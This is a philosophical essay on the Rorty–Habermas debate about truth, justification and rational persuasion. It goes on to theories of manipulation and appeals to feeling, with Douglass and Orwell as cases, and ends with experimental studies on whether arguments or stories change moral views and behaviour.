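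Rorty thought that the word "true" has a smaller role than Habermas supposed. When someone says that a belief is justified but perhaps not true, she is warning that a better-informed audience may one day raise a new objection. Rorty called this the cautionary use. Salis, in *Rorty e Habermas*, an Italian comparison of the two philosophers, lists two other uses. People also call a claim true to endorse it or to repeat it, since to call "snow is white" true is to say that snow is white. In Rorty's view, none of these uses makes truth a goal, because people can recognise when they have met the objections they know of, but not when they have reached the truth. He compared a person who says she can defend a belief against anyone to a village champion who says he could beat the world champion, a claim that may be true but that he is in no position to make.

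On this view, rationality is just a preference for persuasion over force. In a talk called *Universalist Grandeur, Romantic Depth, Pragmatist Cunning*, Rorty adopted Habermas's contrast between reason as a truth-tracking ability built into the mind and communicative reason. He described communicative reason as a kind of willingness, such as the willingness to hear the other side. Like hospitality, this willingness is a virtue that some societies cultivate more than others.

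Habermas's supporters reply that Rorty can't say this consistently. One of them, van Niekerk, notes in *Contingency and universality in the Habermas-Rorty debate* (2005) that Rorty wants to get people to adopt new ways of speaking instead of arguing in the old ones, yet keeps arguing for his own view. The charge fails because Rorty denied only that anyone can justify a claim to all possible audiences. He could still justify his view to a particular audience, and he offered his reasons to philosophers.

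*Does Rorty's Pragmatism Undermine Itself?* defends Rorty against a more technical version of the charge that he contradicts himself. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues that a relativist about justification must still accept some principles of evidence, and that these principles determine what justifies a belief in absolute terms. The paper replies that a person can accept principles as good for certain purposes, so communities with different purposes may have different principles. This clears Rorty of contradicting himself, but it is less reassuring in ethics, where one of a town's purposes might be to keep strangers out.

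### Convincing and talking round

Habermas answered in "Richard Rorty's Pragmatic Turn", first published in 1996. He objected that on Rorty's account a participant can't distinguish convincing someone from talking him into agreeing, or teaching from indoctrination. When the visitor tries to convince the townsman, she thinks her reasons are good, not just effective on him. If justifying a claim only means winning over the audience at hand, the forged order from the duke justifies opening the hall just as well as her argument does. So Habermas concluded that she must be making a claim meant to hold beyond the townsman and his town.

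Rorty's description of his own teaching shows what worried Habermas. In "Universality and Truth" he admits that he didn't treat religious fundamentalists among his students as equal discussion partners, and that he tried to make their parents' views look silly. He says he was as provincial as the Nazi teachers who gave their pupils antisemitic newspapers to read, and differed from them only in serving a better cause.

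Even so, Rorty can draw Habermas's distinction in many cases. The forged order works only while the townsman doesn't know it is forged. Rorty can say that a speaker has convinced the townsman if he would still agree after learning how she did it, and has talked him round if he wouldn't. This test depends only on what the townsman would think if he knew more. Habermas's argument shows that convincing requires some standard beyond present agreement, but not that the standard has to include everybody.

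Rorty's test fails when a community has shaped its members so thoroughly that they approve of how it shaped them. Suppose the town's school teaches the townspeople that outsiders are vermin, and they are grateful even after learning how and why it taught them this. By Rorty's test, the school convinced them. Habermas can object that the school never had to justify its teaching to the outsiders. Rorty can object only that he does not respect the townspeople as an audience.

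Habermas also asked why anyone with Rorty's view would look for agreement beyond their own group. If a claim is true just because "we" find it justified, he wrote, there is "no rational motive for expanding the circle of members". *On Not Selling Human Freedom Short* (Voparil, 2026) quotes this passage and Rorty's answer that moral obligation depends on a moral identity that history has produced. People in Rorty's own culture are troubled that slavery and pogroms once seemed right to white Christians. This gives them a motive, which the townspeople who are grateful to their school lack, to ask whom they are overlooking now.

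### Whether the counterexamples hit

How much the examples of Attila and the three-year-old count against Habermas depends on what he was claiming. In the early 1970s he defined truth as what everyone would agree to in an ideal discussion. He later gave up this definition, partly because of cases like Wellmer's nineteenth-century physicists, who had good reasons to agree on Newton's physics but were wrong. By 1996 he held that a true claim would withstand every attempt to refute it, by anyone at any time, but that this is not what makes it true.

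Cormick thinks nobody should dispute this, since it would be absurd to expect a true claim to withstand objections in French but not in German. But this doesn't settle whom a person should argue with. Rorty's examples count against a duty to argue with everybody. A person seeking the truth would have that duty only if anybody might have a good objection, and a three-year-old, for example, won't have one about trigonometry. Cormick allows that people may have a moral duty to try to convert Nazis, but trying to teach someone is different from expecting to learn from him.

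Habermas had once agreed that the audience must be competent. In lectures at Princeton in 1971, he said that a speaker may assert something if every other competent judge would agree with it. But he saw that this was circular. To know whether an agreement is rational, people must know whether those who reached it were competent, and they can establish that only by reaching another rational agreement. He tried to avoid the circle by requiring only a fair procedure, in which everyone has an equal chance to speak and nobody is pressured. Cormick objects that a fair procedure can't create good arguments if the participants don't have the knowledge to make them. For example, a group that knows nothing about bridges won't design a safe one just because everyone gets the same speaking time.

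Cormick seems right about claims of fact, but moral claims differ in a way that supports Habermas. In the 1996 essay, Habermas argued that people outside a discussion have to act on what they take to be true, and that nobody walks onto a bridge whose stability they doubt. A bridge can fall down even if the engineers agreed it was safe. Habermas thought that no comparable fact, independent of agreement, makes a moral judgement right, so a valid norm just is one that everyone affected would accept under ideal conditions. The relevant knowledge then includes how the norm would affect each person's life, and the refugees can judge its effects on their own lives better than anyone in town. Even the baker's small son has interests that count, though someone else will have to speak for him.

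Attila is a harder case because a ban on pillage affects him more than most people, and the principle requires that he could freely accept it. Habermas has to say that Attila would accept it if he argued on equal terms and gave due weight to other people's interests. But a man who did that would be so unlike Attila that we learn more from the example about what Habermas built into "ideal conditions" than about what everyone could accept.

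### What Rorty conceded to Ramberg

Rorty made an unexpected concession to another critic in the 2000 volume, the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg. Rorty had long treated the vocabulary in which people call each other rational, mistaken or responsible as one useful tool among many, with no more philosophical importance than the vocabulary of physics. Ramberg drew on the philosopher Donald Davidson to argue that this vocabulary is special. Suppose a refugee speaks a language that nobody in the town knows, and the townsman wants to understand a word she uses whenever it rains. He has to assume that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her. He also has to treat her as someone who can make mistakes, and so is subject to standards. Otherwise he can't take her noises as descriptions of anything.

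Rorty agreed, and wrote that this vocabulary is privileged "not by irreducibility, but by inescapability". Nobody can only describe things and never prescribe, because describing is itself an activity with rules. He had also argued that because truth is not an accurate copy of reality's own nature, true statements don't get things right, and he now called this a mistake. But Rydenfelt (2026), in *Remnants of Representationalism*, quotes him as still maintaining that there is no search for truth distinct from the search for happiness, and that the patterns people pick out by talking about positrons are no more real than those they pick out by talking about Zeus, only more useful.

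Rorty now accepted that speakers can't avoid norms, but these norms are much thinner than the ones Apel and Habermas defended. Voparil points out that Davidson expressly distinguished them from norms of responsibility, obligation or morality. A guard can torture his prisoners even though, in understanding their pleas, he has already treated them as mostly rational speakers in Davidson's sense.

Voparil therefore thinks that the concession leaves Rorty's moral and political commitments unexplained, and he proposes what he calls democratic normativity to explain them. On this view, standards come from the practices of particular communities, but people can still criticise and improve them with reasons. Arguing well means trying to understand one's opponents more than trying to beat them, and it includes listening to people whom one's community has ignored. Voparil also adopts Ramberg's correction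 to Rorty's account of vocabularies. People see a vocabulary clearly only once they have begun to leave it behind, so nobody ever faces two complete vocabularies and chooses one without reasons. This removes much of the contrast between argument and redescription, and brings Rorty much closer to Habermas. It still doesn't give a community uninterested in outsiders a reason to take an interest in them.

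Rydenfelt thinks that even the revised Rorty draws too sharp a line between choosing a vocabulary, which is a matter of usefulness, and choosing what to say in it, which is a matter of getting things right. Vocabularies are useful largely because they help people predict what they will experience, so the two choices can't be separated. He suggests that moral words also pick out patterns in experience, and that people can test norms by their consequences, as Dewey proposed. A town might then learn from the results that it was wrong to close its hall. But somebody would have to decide whose experience to count, and the refugees' would be very different from the council's.

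### How much still divides them

Rorty and Habermas both thought that modern people can no longer see morality as a given part of reality and must regard it as something they construct. In a 2003 review of Habermas's *Truth and Justification*, Rorty wrote that they still disagreed about whether to give up the idea of a given reality in science as well, and about whether it matters if the morality people construct is only local. Habermas held that the prohibition of torture rests on the human ability to give and ask for reasons, while Rorty was content to think of it as a recent innovation of the European Enlightenment.

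The disagreement about science makes little difference to ethics. Noori, in *A Critique of Foundations of Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action*, argues that Habermas's appeals to truth and universality don't fit his own rejection of metaphysics. If that is right, Habermas would have to move even closer to Rorty or bring some metaphysics back. Habermas and Rorty would have supported the same laws on torture. If Habermas's derivation fails where it seems to, he can't show that the torturer contradicts himself, so the prohibition depends on enough people caring about it, as Rorty said.

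Habermas and Rorty still differ over what someone can say to the town council. Suppose the council posts guards at the hall and also tells the refugees that they *ought* to stay away because the rule is fair. It is then making a claim to the refugees, and it can't reasonably add that their objections don't matter. The council could avoid making that claim by relying on the guards alone. But most governments want the people they turn away to regard the decision as legitimate, and Habermas's argument works against any such government without needing a universal ground. Rorty could have used the argument too, because it requires only that the council stand by what it has said, and it relies on the preference for persuasion over force that he wanted to keep.

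## When does an appeal to feeling give a reason, and when does it manipulate?

A preference for persuasion over force does not rule out manipulation. A man who invents an atrocity to turn a town against its neighbours uses no force, and neither did the visitor who told the townsman about the baker. Trusting arguments and distrusting appeals to feeling would not separate the two cases, because it would condemn the story about the baker along with the invented one. It also assumes that reason and feeling are opposed.

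### Feelings that can be mistaken

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum argues that emotions can be false, which Hume denied because he thought passions don't represent anything. She follows the Stoics in treating an emotion as a kind of judgement, though she rejects their advice to get rid of emotions. On this view, a woman who is afraid of a growling dog judges that something she cares about, such as her leg, is in danger. If the dog is behind a fence, her fear is mistaken in the way a belief can be.

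On Nussbaum's account, compassion contains three judgements: that someone is suffering seriously, that it isn't her own fault, and that her welfare is among the things one cares about. The burned street and the eleven nights of walking bear on whether the baker is suffering, and the soldiers bear on whether it was her fault. The townsman could check these things by going to the camp. It is harder to say what would make the third judgement correct. If it only reports what he cares about, then the story made it true by getting him to care, and didn't show him anything. If it means that she *deserves* his concern, he could be wrong about it, but then the dispute between Rorty and the realists applies to this judgement too.

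The usual objection to treating emotions as judgements is that someone can fear flying while knowing that the plane is safe. If her fear is a judgement that the plane is unsafe, she holds contradictory beliefs, which seems odd. Nussbaum replies that people do hold contradictory beliefs, especially ones they acquired young. Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions, since two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. On either view, her fear misrepresents the plane as dangerous, so a feeling can be accurate or inaccurate.

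A fitting feeling doesn't settle what to do. Even if the townsman's pity is entirely fitting, the hall may have a rotten roof, which also bears on the decision.

### Conviction without argument

The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different worry in a 1980 review of Stephen Clark's *The Moral Status of Animals*. She objected that appeals to the heart can't convince people who don't already lean that way, and that a writer who wants to reach them has to argue rather than just assert. The baker's story might persuade a man who once took in a flooded family but not his less sympathetic brother.

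The American philosopher Cora Diamond answered O'Neill in "Anything but Argument?" (1982). She thought O'Neill had left writers only two options, to argue or to play on sympathies that readers already have. Dickens did neither when he wrote about children. He described the world as a frightened child sees it, and readers who had never given a child's point of view much thought became interested in it, and their sympathies changed. Diamond didn't think every moving book deserves its effect. Readers can ask whether a book gets them to look harder at something or only to enjoy their own tears, and answering that takes thought, though not always an argument.

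*Morality in a Realistic Spirit*, a collection of essays inspired by her work, describes her wider complaint that philosophers deflect attention from realities such as the Holocaust or the industrial treatment of animals. They do this by treating these realities as fully understood in terms of familiar notions like sentience and rationality. The townsman could likewise agree that every refugee is sentient and homeless without taking in what has happened to any of them.

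Arguments have trouble meeting O'Neill's demand too. The first visitor's argument worked only on someone who already thought that blameless people should get shelter, and attempts to find an argument that reaches everyone have had little success. So stories can't be inferior just because they fail to move some people. O'Neill could make the better point that the stories of the baker and of the refugee who robbed a farmer both move the townsman, so he needs something else to decide between them. Diamond would say that he needs to attend to both critically. If he does, he will soon ask how many refugees are like the robber and whether one man's crime counts against the rest, and people settle questions like these by arguing.

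### What a story can supply

The baker's story could have given the townsman any of these:

- **Facts.** He may not have known that soldiers were burning people's streets. The story supports a conclusion about the camp only if it is true and the baker's case is fairly typical.
- **Attention to what he had ignored.** He knew there were children in the camp but had never thought about them. Attention adds no premise, but it can correct a judgement that left something out. It can also distort one, for instance if the baker's ordeal makes him forget the poor of his own town.
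- **A new application of a concept he accepts.** He already believed in being a good neighbour, and the story may lead him to see the baker as one. No rule forces him to extend the word, but he can ask whether the likeness matters. She is nearby, she needs help, and he can give it.
- **Motivation.** He may have agreed for weeks that the town should open the hall, and the story finally gets him out of his chair to fetch the key.

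Facts, attention and new applications of a concept can all bear on whether the town should open the hall, but motivation can't, because a listener could be just as eager to act on a false claim. A speaker who supplies only motivation has therefore not justified her claim, though she may have done a lot of good, since many people accept a duty but need encouragement to act on it.

### Douglass declines to argue

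In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, Frederick Douglass combined argument and feeling while claiming to have no use for argument. Douglass, a renowned orator who had escaped from slavery, gave the speech on 5 July 1852 to a mostly white audience at the Ladies' Anti-Slavery Society of Rochester, New York. He imagined a listener telling him that abolitionists would do better to argue more and denounce less. He replied that where everything is plain there is nothing to argue, and that the times called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

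Douglass then argued that he did not need to prove that the slave is a man, because slaveholders had already conceded that slaves were moral and responsible beings. Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of those if a white man did. Southern states also made it an offence to teach slaves to read and write, and nobody passes such laws about cattle. He said he did not need to prove that a man is entitled to liberty either, because his listeners had already declared it. He added that every man knows slavery is wrong *for him*.

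Douglass found a further inconsistency in the slave trade. The government denounced the foreign trade as piracy and paid for a naval squadron off Africa to stop it, while Americans treated the men who sold slaves between states as honourable. He said he did not intend to argue whether the Constitution protected slavery, but he immediately asked what people would think if a deed meant to give Rochester a tract of land never mentioned land.

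These are good arguments, and they work much like some that philosophers produced a century later. The point about Virginia resembles Apel's search for performative contradictions, because it shows that slaveholders acted on an assumption that contradicted what they said. The remark that every man knows slavery is wrong for him becomes an argument against enslaving anyone once we add Hare's demand that moral prescriptions be universal. These arguments don't depend on a universal ground, and a listener could escape parts of them by giving up what he had professed. Senator John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery, had done so in 1848 when he rejected the claim that all men are born free and equal.

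Orators have long claimed to pass over a subject while discussing it, but Douglass also had a reason for doing so. Proving at length that slaves were human would have treated the question as open, and he said it would make him ridiculous and insult his listeners' understanding. He thought they already accepted the premises but weren't troubled enough by the conclusion. If he was right, Nussbaum's view that wrongdoers often half know what they are doing fits American slavery better than Rorty's view that they don't see their victims as human. The Virginia statutes support Douglass here, because worrying that slaves will learn to read means recognizing that they have human abilities.

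The indignation Douglass tried to arouse also fitted the facts. The Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 paid a judge ten dollars for each person he sent into slavery and five for each he released. Anger at such a law is a response to the case itself, which is the kind of feeling Aristotle seems to have accepted. His arguments exposed inconsistencies that his listeners had tolerated, and his irony made those inconsistencies harder to tolerate.

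### Particular and universal audiences

Douglass relied on what Americans professed, but he also made a claim about every man alive. Chaïm Perelman, a Polish-born Belgian philosopher, and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca built a theory around this difference in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). Perelman had found that formal logic did not help him choose between rival values, so the two studied how lawyers, preachers, politicians and philosophers argue about them.

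They used "persuade" more narrowly than most people do. In their terms, a speaker persuades when she offers arguments she expects only a particular audience to accept, and convinces when she offers arguments she thinks any reasonable person should accept. They called these reasonable people the universal audience. The visitor might tell the townsman that the next town has opened its hall and its people are laughing at his town. That could persuade him, but she wouldn't expect anyone who didn't share the rivalry to accept the argument.

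One objection is that each speaker has to imagine the universal audience, and does so from the people he has known. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca acknowledged that every person and every culture has its own version. The town council could imagine an audience of sensible householders, find that its case for locking the hall convinces them all, and dismiss any refugee who disagrees as unreasonable.

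This shows that appealing to the universal audience can't guarantee that a conclusion is justified, though it can make a speaker more careful. If the visitor asks how her case would sound to a refugee, or to a widow who pays the town's taxes, she may find that part of it works only because the townsman is vain. Real refugees and widows can also correct her, which is one reason Habermas wanted real discussions. The distinction is not between stories and arguments, since a speaker can address the baker's story to everyone and a syllogism to one town's prejudices.

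### Two stories and five tests

Suppose another visitor tells the townsman about a baker and her son, but says that herders from the hills led the soldiers to her street and cheered while it burned. The visitor made this up. The herders graze land that he wants to buy, and he hopes the town will drive them out.

Most people would say that he manipulates the townsman and that the visitor with the true story doesn't. It is surprisingly hard to find a definition that explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The choice affects what people say about advertising and medical consent, and about developers' rules on how an AI may influence people. Bypassing reason can mean several things, so five tests result:

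| An influence manipulates if it... | The true and typical story | The invented story |
|---|---|---|
| skips the listener's reasoning altogether | No | No, because he has to infer that the herders are dangerous |
| works in a way he doesn't notice | Possibly, if he misses what the details are doing to him | Yes, because he doesn't know it is a lie |
| works by non-rational means, such as feeling | Yes | Yes |
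| tricks him into a faulty belief, feeling or focus of attention | No | Yes |
| puts pressure on him, short of coercion | Only if the setting does | Only if the setting does |

If manipulation means literally bypassing someone's reasoning, hardly anything qualifies except subliminal advertising as people imagine it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. That definition includes lying but leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a new phone, though people commonly call nagging manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking would then be manipulative, and so would the Golden Rule whenever someone uses it to get another person to imagine being on the receiving end. One could reply that some feelings are rational, as Nussbaum's theory implies, but then one has to say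 which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

The trickery account does best on this pair of stories. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. The liar gives the townsman a false belief and an unwarranted hatred. The account also explains what is wrong with telling the true story of the robber when the teller knows he was an exception.

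Its defenders disagree about whose standards count. Suppose a third man hears the tale about the herders, believes it, and repeats it in good faith. He is a manipulator if the standards are objective, even though he is as deceived as his listeners, but not if manipulators must fall short of their own standards. It seems fairer to say that he doesn't manipulate anybody. His listeners still end up hating the herders for no good reason, so a speaker's honesty doesn't guarantee that his listeners' beliefs are justified.

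*Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper on these theories, calls the trickery account the most influential but argues that it fails where it matters most. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are well-known gaps in the account, since neither has to involve trickery. An early pressure account, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, describes a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The baker's story could apply similar pressure if the visitor told it at a crowded supper and then asked the townsman, in front of everyone, what he meant to do about it. Most writers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation. Some therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, while others, such as Shlomo Cohen, think that no list of conditions covers every case.

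Michael Klenk argues instead that manipulation depends on the speaker's attitude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons to the person he influences. A visitor who would have told any story that worked therefore manipulates the townsman, even if the story he picks is true and typical. If Klenk is right, a manipulator can still give the townsman a good reason to open the hall. Whether the speaker manipulated him is then a separate question from whether his new belief is justified, and a defence of sentimental education has to answer both.

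Manipulation may also be right on balance. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and few people would blame him. Someone might similarly lie to get the hall open during a blizzard. But the lie wouldn't give the townsman a reason, and if the liar had time to convince him honestly, she should have done that.

No single definition is clearly best, but the cases suggest a rough answer. An appeal to feeling gives a reason to the extent that what arouses the feeling is true, bears on the claim and isn't a misleading sample. The speaker manipulates if he knows that his appeal fails one of these tests or doesn't care whether it does, or if he penalizes disagreement in a way that has nothing to do with the claim.

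### Winston and O'Brien

MacIntyre accused emotivists of losing the distinction between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Critics press a similar charge against Rorty, who said he saw no point in sorting persuasion into rational and nonrational kinds. Rorty discussed a very hard case, the torture of Winston Smith in George Orwell's novel *1984*. Winston writes in his diary that freedom is the freedom to say that two plus two make four. O'Brien, an official of the ruling Party, tortures him until he briefly sees five fingers where there are four. Later O'Brien threatens him with rats, and Winston begs him to set them on Julia, the woman he loves.

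In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity*, Rorty argued that what matters in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is whether Winston can say what he believes without getting hurt, not whether two plus two really is four. Many other readers take the novel as a defence of objective truth. "If we take care of freedom, truth can take care of itself," Rorty wrote. On his reading, O'Brien makes Winston believe that two plus two is five only to break him, by making him believe and want things that he can't afterwards fit into any account of who he is. Once Winston has wished the rats on Julia, he can no longer think of himself as the man who loved her. Rorty also thought that no argument could refute O'Brien, and that nothing in human nature ensures that people like him will lose.

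In *Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth*, the American philosopher James Conant argues that Rorty misreads Orwell. Conant lists eight realist theses, including the claim that an independent moral order settles every moral question, and agrees with Rorty that people can reject them all without losing anything they should want. But he thinks that if everyone adopted Rorty's vocabulary, they would lose the means to say what Orwell most wanted to say. Orwell wrote that the fading of "the very concept of objective truth" frightened him more than bombs.

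*Nineteen Eighty-Four* helps to explain Orwell's fear. The Party claims to have invented the aeroplane, but Winston remembers aeroplanes from before the Party took power. Nobody he can safely ask will back him up. He needs to be able to think that everyone else is wrong, and he couldn't think that if "true" meant only "accepted by my community".

Rorty separated truth from justification, so he can answer this part of the charge by saying that Winston is right about the aeroplanes whatever everyone else accepts. His slogan is harder to defend. The Party takes away people's freedom partly by falsifying the records they would need to disagree with it. In a town where anyone may speak but nobody has recorded who burned the bakery, the man with the story about the herders may well succeed. Somebody has to keep records and care whether they are accurate, and free speech alone doesn't ensure that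 anybody will.

It doesn't follow that liberals need a realist theory of truth. The article *Revisiting truth and freedom in Orwell and Rorty* finds no positive connection between realism and political liberalism, and only minimal, negative connections between Rorty's view of truth and a basic commitment to liberal democracy. This seems right, since a secret policeman can believe in objective truth and still work to conceal it.

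### Redescription that humiliates

Rorty recognised that O'Brien's power is related to one he himself recommended. He admitted in the same book that redescription often humiliates people, because it can make what matters most to them look futile or out of date. His example was an adult who calls a child's small treasures trash and throws them away. He pointed out that philosophers who believe in a true human nature also redescribe people, but they can say they are showing a person what he really was all along, a comfort that an ironist can't offer. Rorty's remedy was to keep the more drastic redescriptions for one's private life, and in public to watch for ways other people can be humiliated.

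Rorty can object to some redescriptions as cruel, since his liberals oppose cruelty above all. He can condemn O'Brien and the slander against the herders on this ground, but it is awkward for his own attempts to make the views of his fundamentalist students' parents look silly.

But cruelty and manipulation often occur separately. A swindler who flatters the townsman out of his savings may never humiliate him. Douglass told an audience that had just celebrated independence that, to the slave, its festival was a sham and its prayers were hypocrisy. He meant this to hurt, and Rorty would surely not have wanted him to spare his listeners. The charge was fair because it was true, so a rule against humiliation can't replace a concern for the truth of what people say.

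### Free institutions and the charge of circularity

Rorty's main reply was political. He held that discussion is free when the press, courts, elections and universities are free, when most people can read, and when peace and wealth give them time to listen to many sorts of people. He didn't think a theory of reason could add much to this. In his view, a liberal society is content to call "true" whatever emerges from discussion under these conditions.

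One objection is that the list is circular because it presupposes the distinction it is supposed to replace. A court is free only if evidence, not bribes, sways the judge, so anyone who calls it free must already know how to tell reasons from other influences. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because people can find out whether a judge took money, or whether editors are in prison, without a theory of reason.

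The larger difficulty is that Rorty contrasted persuasion with force, and manipulation usually isn't force. The man who slanders the herders may live in a town with honest courts and a lively newspaper, where the herders may expose him within a week. That shows why a newspaper is valuable, but it doesn't explain what he did wrong when he told the story. To explain that, Rorty has to say that the man lied. He can say this, since he never proposed to give up the word, but then he is relying on ordinary standards of honesty and evidence, which free institutions protect but do not replace.

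Critics also charge that Rorty can defend free institutions only to people who already want them. The pragmatist philosopher Cheryl Misak, in an essay on the website Forma de Vida, argues that his view leaves us with nothing to say to those who disagree. She quotes his remark that his position on truth is "neutral between social democracy and fascism". Rorty accepted that his defence of liberalism was circular, but thought any defence of a final vocabulary must be. He had a point, since a reason for caring about reasons can appeal only to someone who already cares about them.

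Misak shows that Rorty could have appealed to more people than he did. She follows Dewey, who held that all inquiry requires people to be able to offer hypotheses, criticise them and be heard. A council that cares nothing for liberalism may still want to know whether the river will flood, and would then have a reason not to silence the people who live beside it. This argument won't move Orwell's O'Brien, who doesn't want to find anything out, but it may move many governments that Rorty's appeal to shared liberal hopes would not.

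Rorty's own practice also suggests that he had more to say about justification than he admitted. *Rorty's socio-ethnocentrism* (Dzhokhadze, 2020) reports the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that Rorty can't have believed justification depends on what the majority accepts, because he went on thinking his philosophical views justified when most of his contemporaries rejected them. Rorty could answer that he was writing for a better audience than the one he had. But to call an audience better, he needs some standard besides its agreement with him, and he would have done well to state it.

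Welsch (2004), in *Richard Rorty*, finds a similar mismatch. Rorty said that philosophers can't argue from one basic vocabulary against another, yet Welsch thinks he gave a sound argument against realism. Realists speak of a reality prior to every description, but in calling it that they have already described it. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it is an attempt to show that the opponent's own words conflict, so it needs no neutral ground. Douglass did the same with the laws of Virginia. Rorty could have recommended this method alongside sentimental education without changing his mind about foundations. Someone could ask the man who slandered the herders what he would call such a story if they had told it about him. He may not care about the inconsistency, but the townspeople listening to him probably will.

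## What changes moral views in practice?

Rorty's advice to concentrate on sentimental education depends on his claim that stories have done far more than arguments to widen people's moral concern. Researchers can test part of this claim by assigning people at random to hear an argument, a story or neither, and then checking what they believe and do, ideally months later. They can't use experiments to test what made the human rights culture grow over two centuries, so that evidence has to come from history.

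### Running out of reasons

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, gives the best-known account of why arguments might matter little. On his social intuitionist model, a person who hears about an act feels almost at once that it is wrong or fine, and looks for reasons afterwards. When she offers those reasons to other people, they may change their minds, but Haidt thought this usually happens because her words prompt a new intuition in them, or simply because they learn what she thinks. He thought people rarely overcome their own intuitions through private reasoning. On this model, the first visitor's question about the flooded family may have worked by bringing back what the townsman felt when he saw them in the lower street.

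Much of Haidt's evidence came from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and never do it again. In 2000 Haidt and two colleagues told the story to about thirty students, and an interviewer answered each objection they raised, for example by reminding a student who worried about birth defects that the siblings had used contraception. Stanley (2019) reports that the share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Haidt called it moral dumbfounding when people kept condemning the act after running out of reasons. He and his colleagues never published the study in a journal.

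Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had run out of reasons. A listener may not believe that nobody was harmed, or may think the siblings took a dreadful risk even if they were lucky. When Royzman and his colleagues asked people, many did not accept that the act was harmless. In one of their experiments, only 14 of 53 people had no supporting reason left, judging by their own answers. Three of the 14 disapproved, and one of those three held on stubbornly, as Haidt had described. Other psychologists have since found more dumbfounded people than that, but the number depends heavily on how they decide that someone has no reason.

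Even a truly dumbfounded person may be behaving sensibly. If a clever stranger gave the townsman an argument he couldn't refute for selling his children, he would be right to keep them and look for the mistake later. The story also concerns a strong taboo, and an interview leaves little time to think. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people the same story with an argument that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding, which contraception also prevents. People who had to wait two minutes before answering judged the siblings more leniently after this argument than after a weak one. The experiment was fairly small, but it suggests that Haidt's interviews made argument look weaker than it is.

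### An argument about eating meat

Arguments had a better chance to change views in ordinary philosophy classes. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a short video and joined a 50-minute discussion. According to Scientific American, the researchers chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are unstable and because eating is easy to measure. They looked at anonymised meal-card purchases without the students' knowledge.

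Meat's share of purchases fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. The researchers had receipts for only 495 of the students. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. The result surprised people who knew Schwitzgebel's earlier work. In a survey with Joshua Rust, he found that ethics professors condemned eating meat far more often than professors outside philosophy did, but were about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal.

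The experiment left open whether the argument had changed what the students ate, because some of them had also watched the video. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument by the philosopher James Rachels, and also showed half of them footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who saw the footage and those who didn't. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%. The fall may have been bigger among students who saw the footage, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 students, too few to tell.

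The main finding therefore replicated, although a weakness is that the second comparison group was made up of other students who had not been randomly assigned to it. In a separate trial by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, students also bought less meat after a talk, this one on climate and health, and the difference lasted three years.

These were moral questions, and the students changed what they did as well as what they said. Discussion may have helped, since students who hear classmates agree with an argument face some social pressure to agree too. But the footage, which Rorty would have expected to matter most, made little visible difference. Rachels's argument resembles the first visitor's. It starts from the widely accepted premise that causing pain without a good enough reason is wrong, and adds facts about farms. Rorty allowed that argument can work among people who share premises,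 so the meat studies contradict his emphasis more than his theory. They don't show that an argument from pure reason, such as Gewirth's, would have changed what anyone ate.

### The pond and the photograph

Researchers can use donations to compare an argument directly with an emotional appeal. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) asked American adults how much of a $100 prize they would give to a charity fighting global poverty if they won it. Some first read a version of an argument by Peter Singer. This version included the claims that almost everyone thinks we should save a child drowning in a shallow pond in front of us, that most people agree distant lives matter as much as nearby ones, and that people evolved to favour their own group but need not act on that bias. Other participants saw a photograph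 of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped.

Among the 975 people analyzed, those who read no appeal pledged $35.66 on average. The argument raised the average to $41.83 and the photograph raised it to $45.51, but the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. People given both appeals did not clearly pledge more than people given one. Lindauer and his colleagues measured only an immediate pledge, so nobody knows how long either effect would have lasted.

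The result for the argument is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and in the main analysis the argument's effect would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Both appeals also opened with the same paragraph about malnourished children and the agencies that can help them, which the comparison group didn't read. That paragraph might have raised donations by itself, in which case neither the pond nor the photograph added much. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2025), Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, who have run their own experiments on the question, still describe the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

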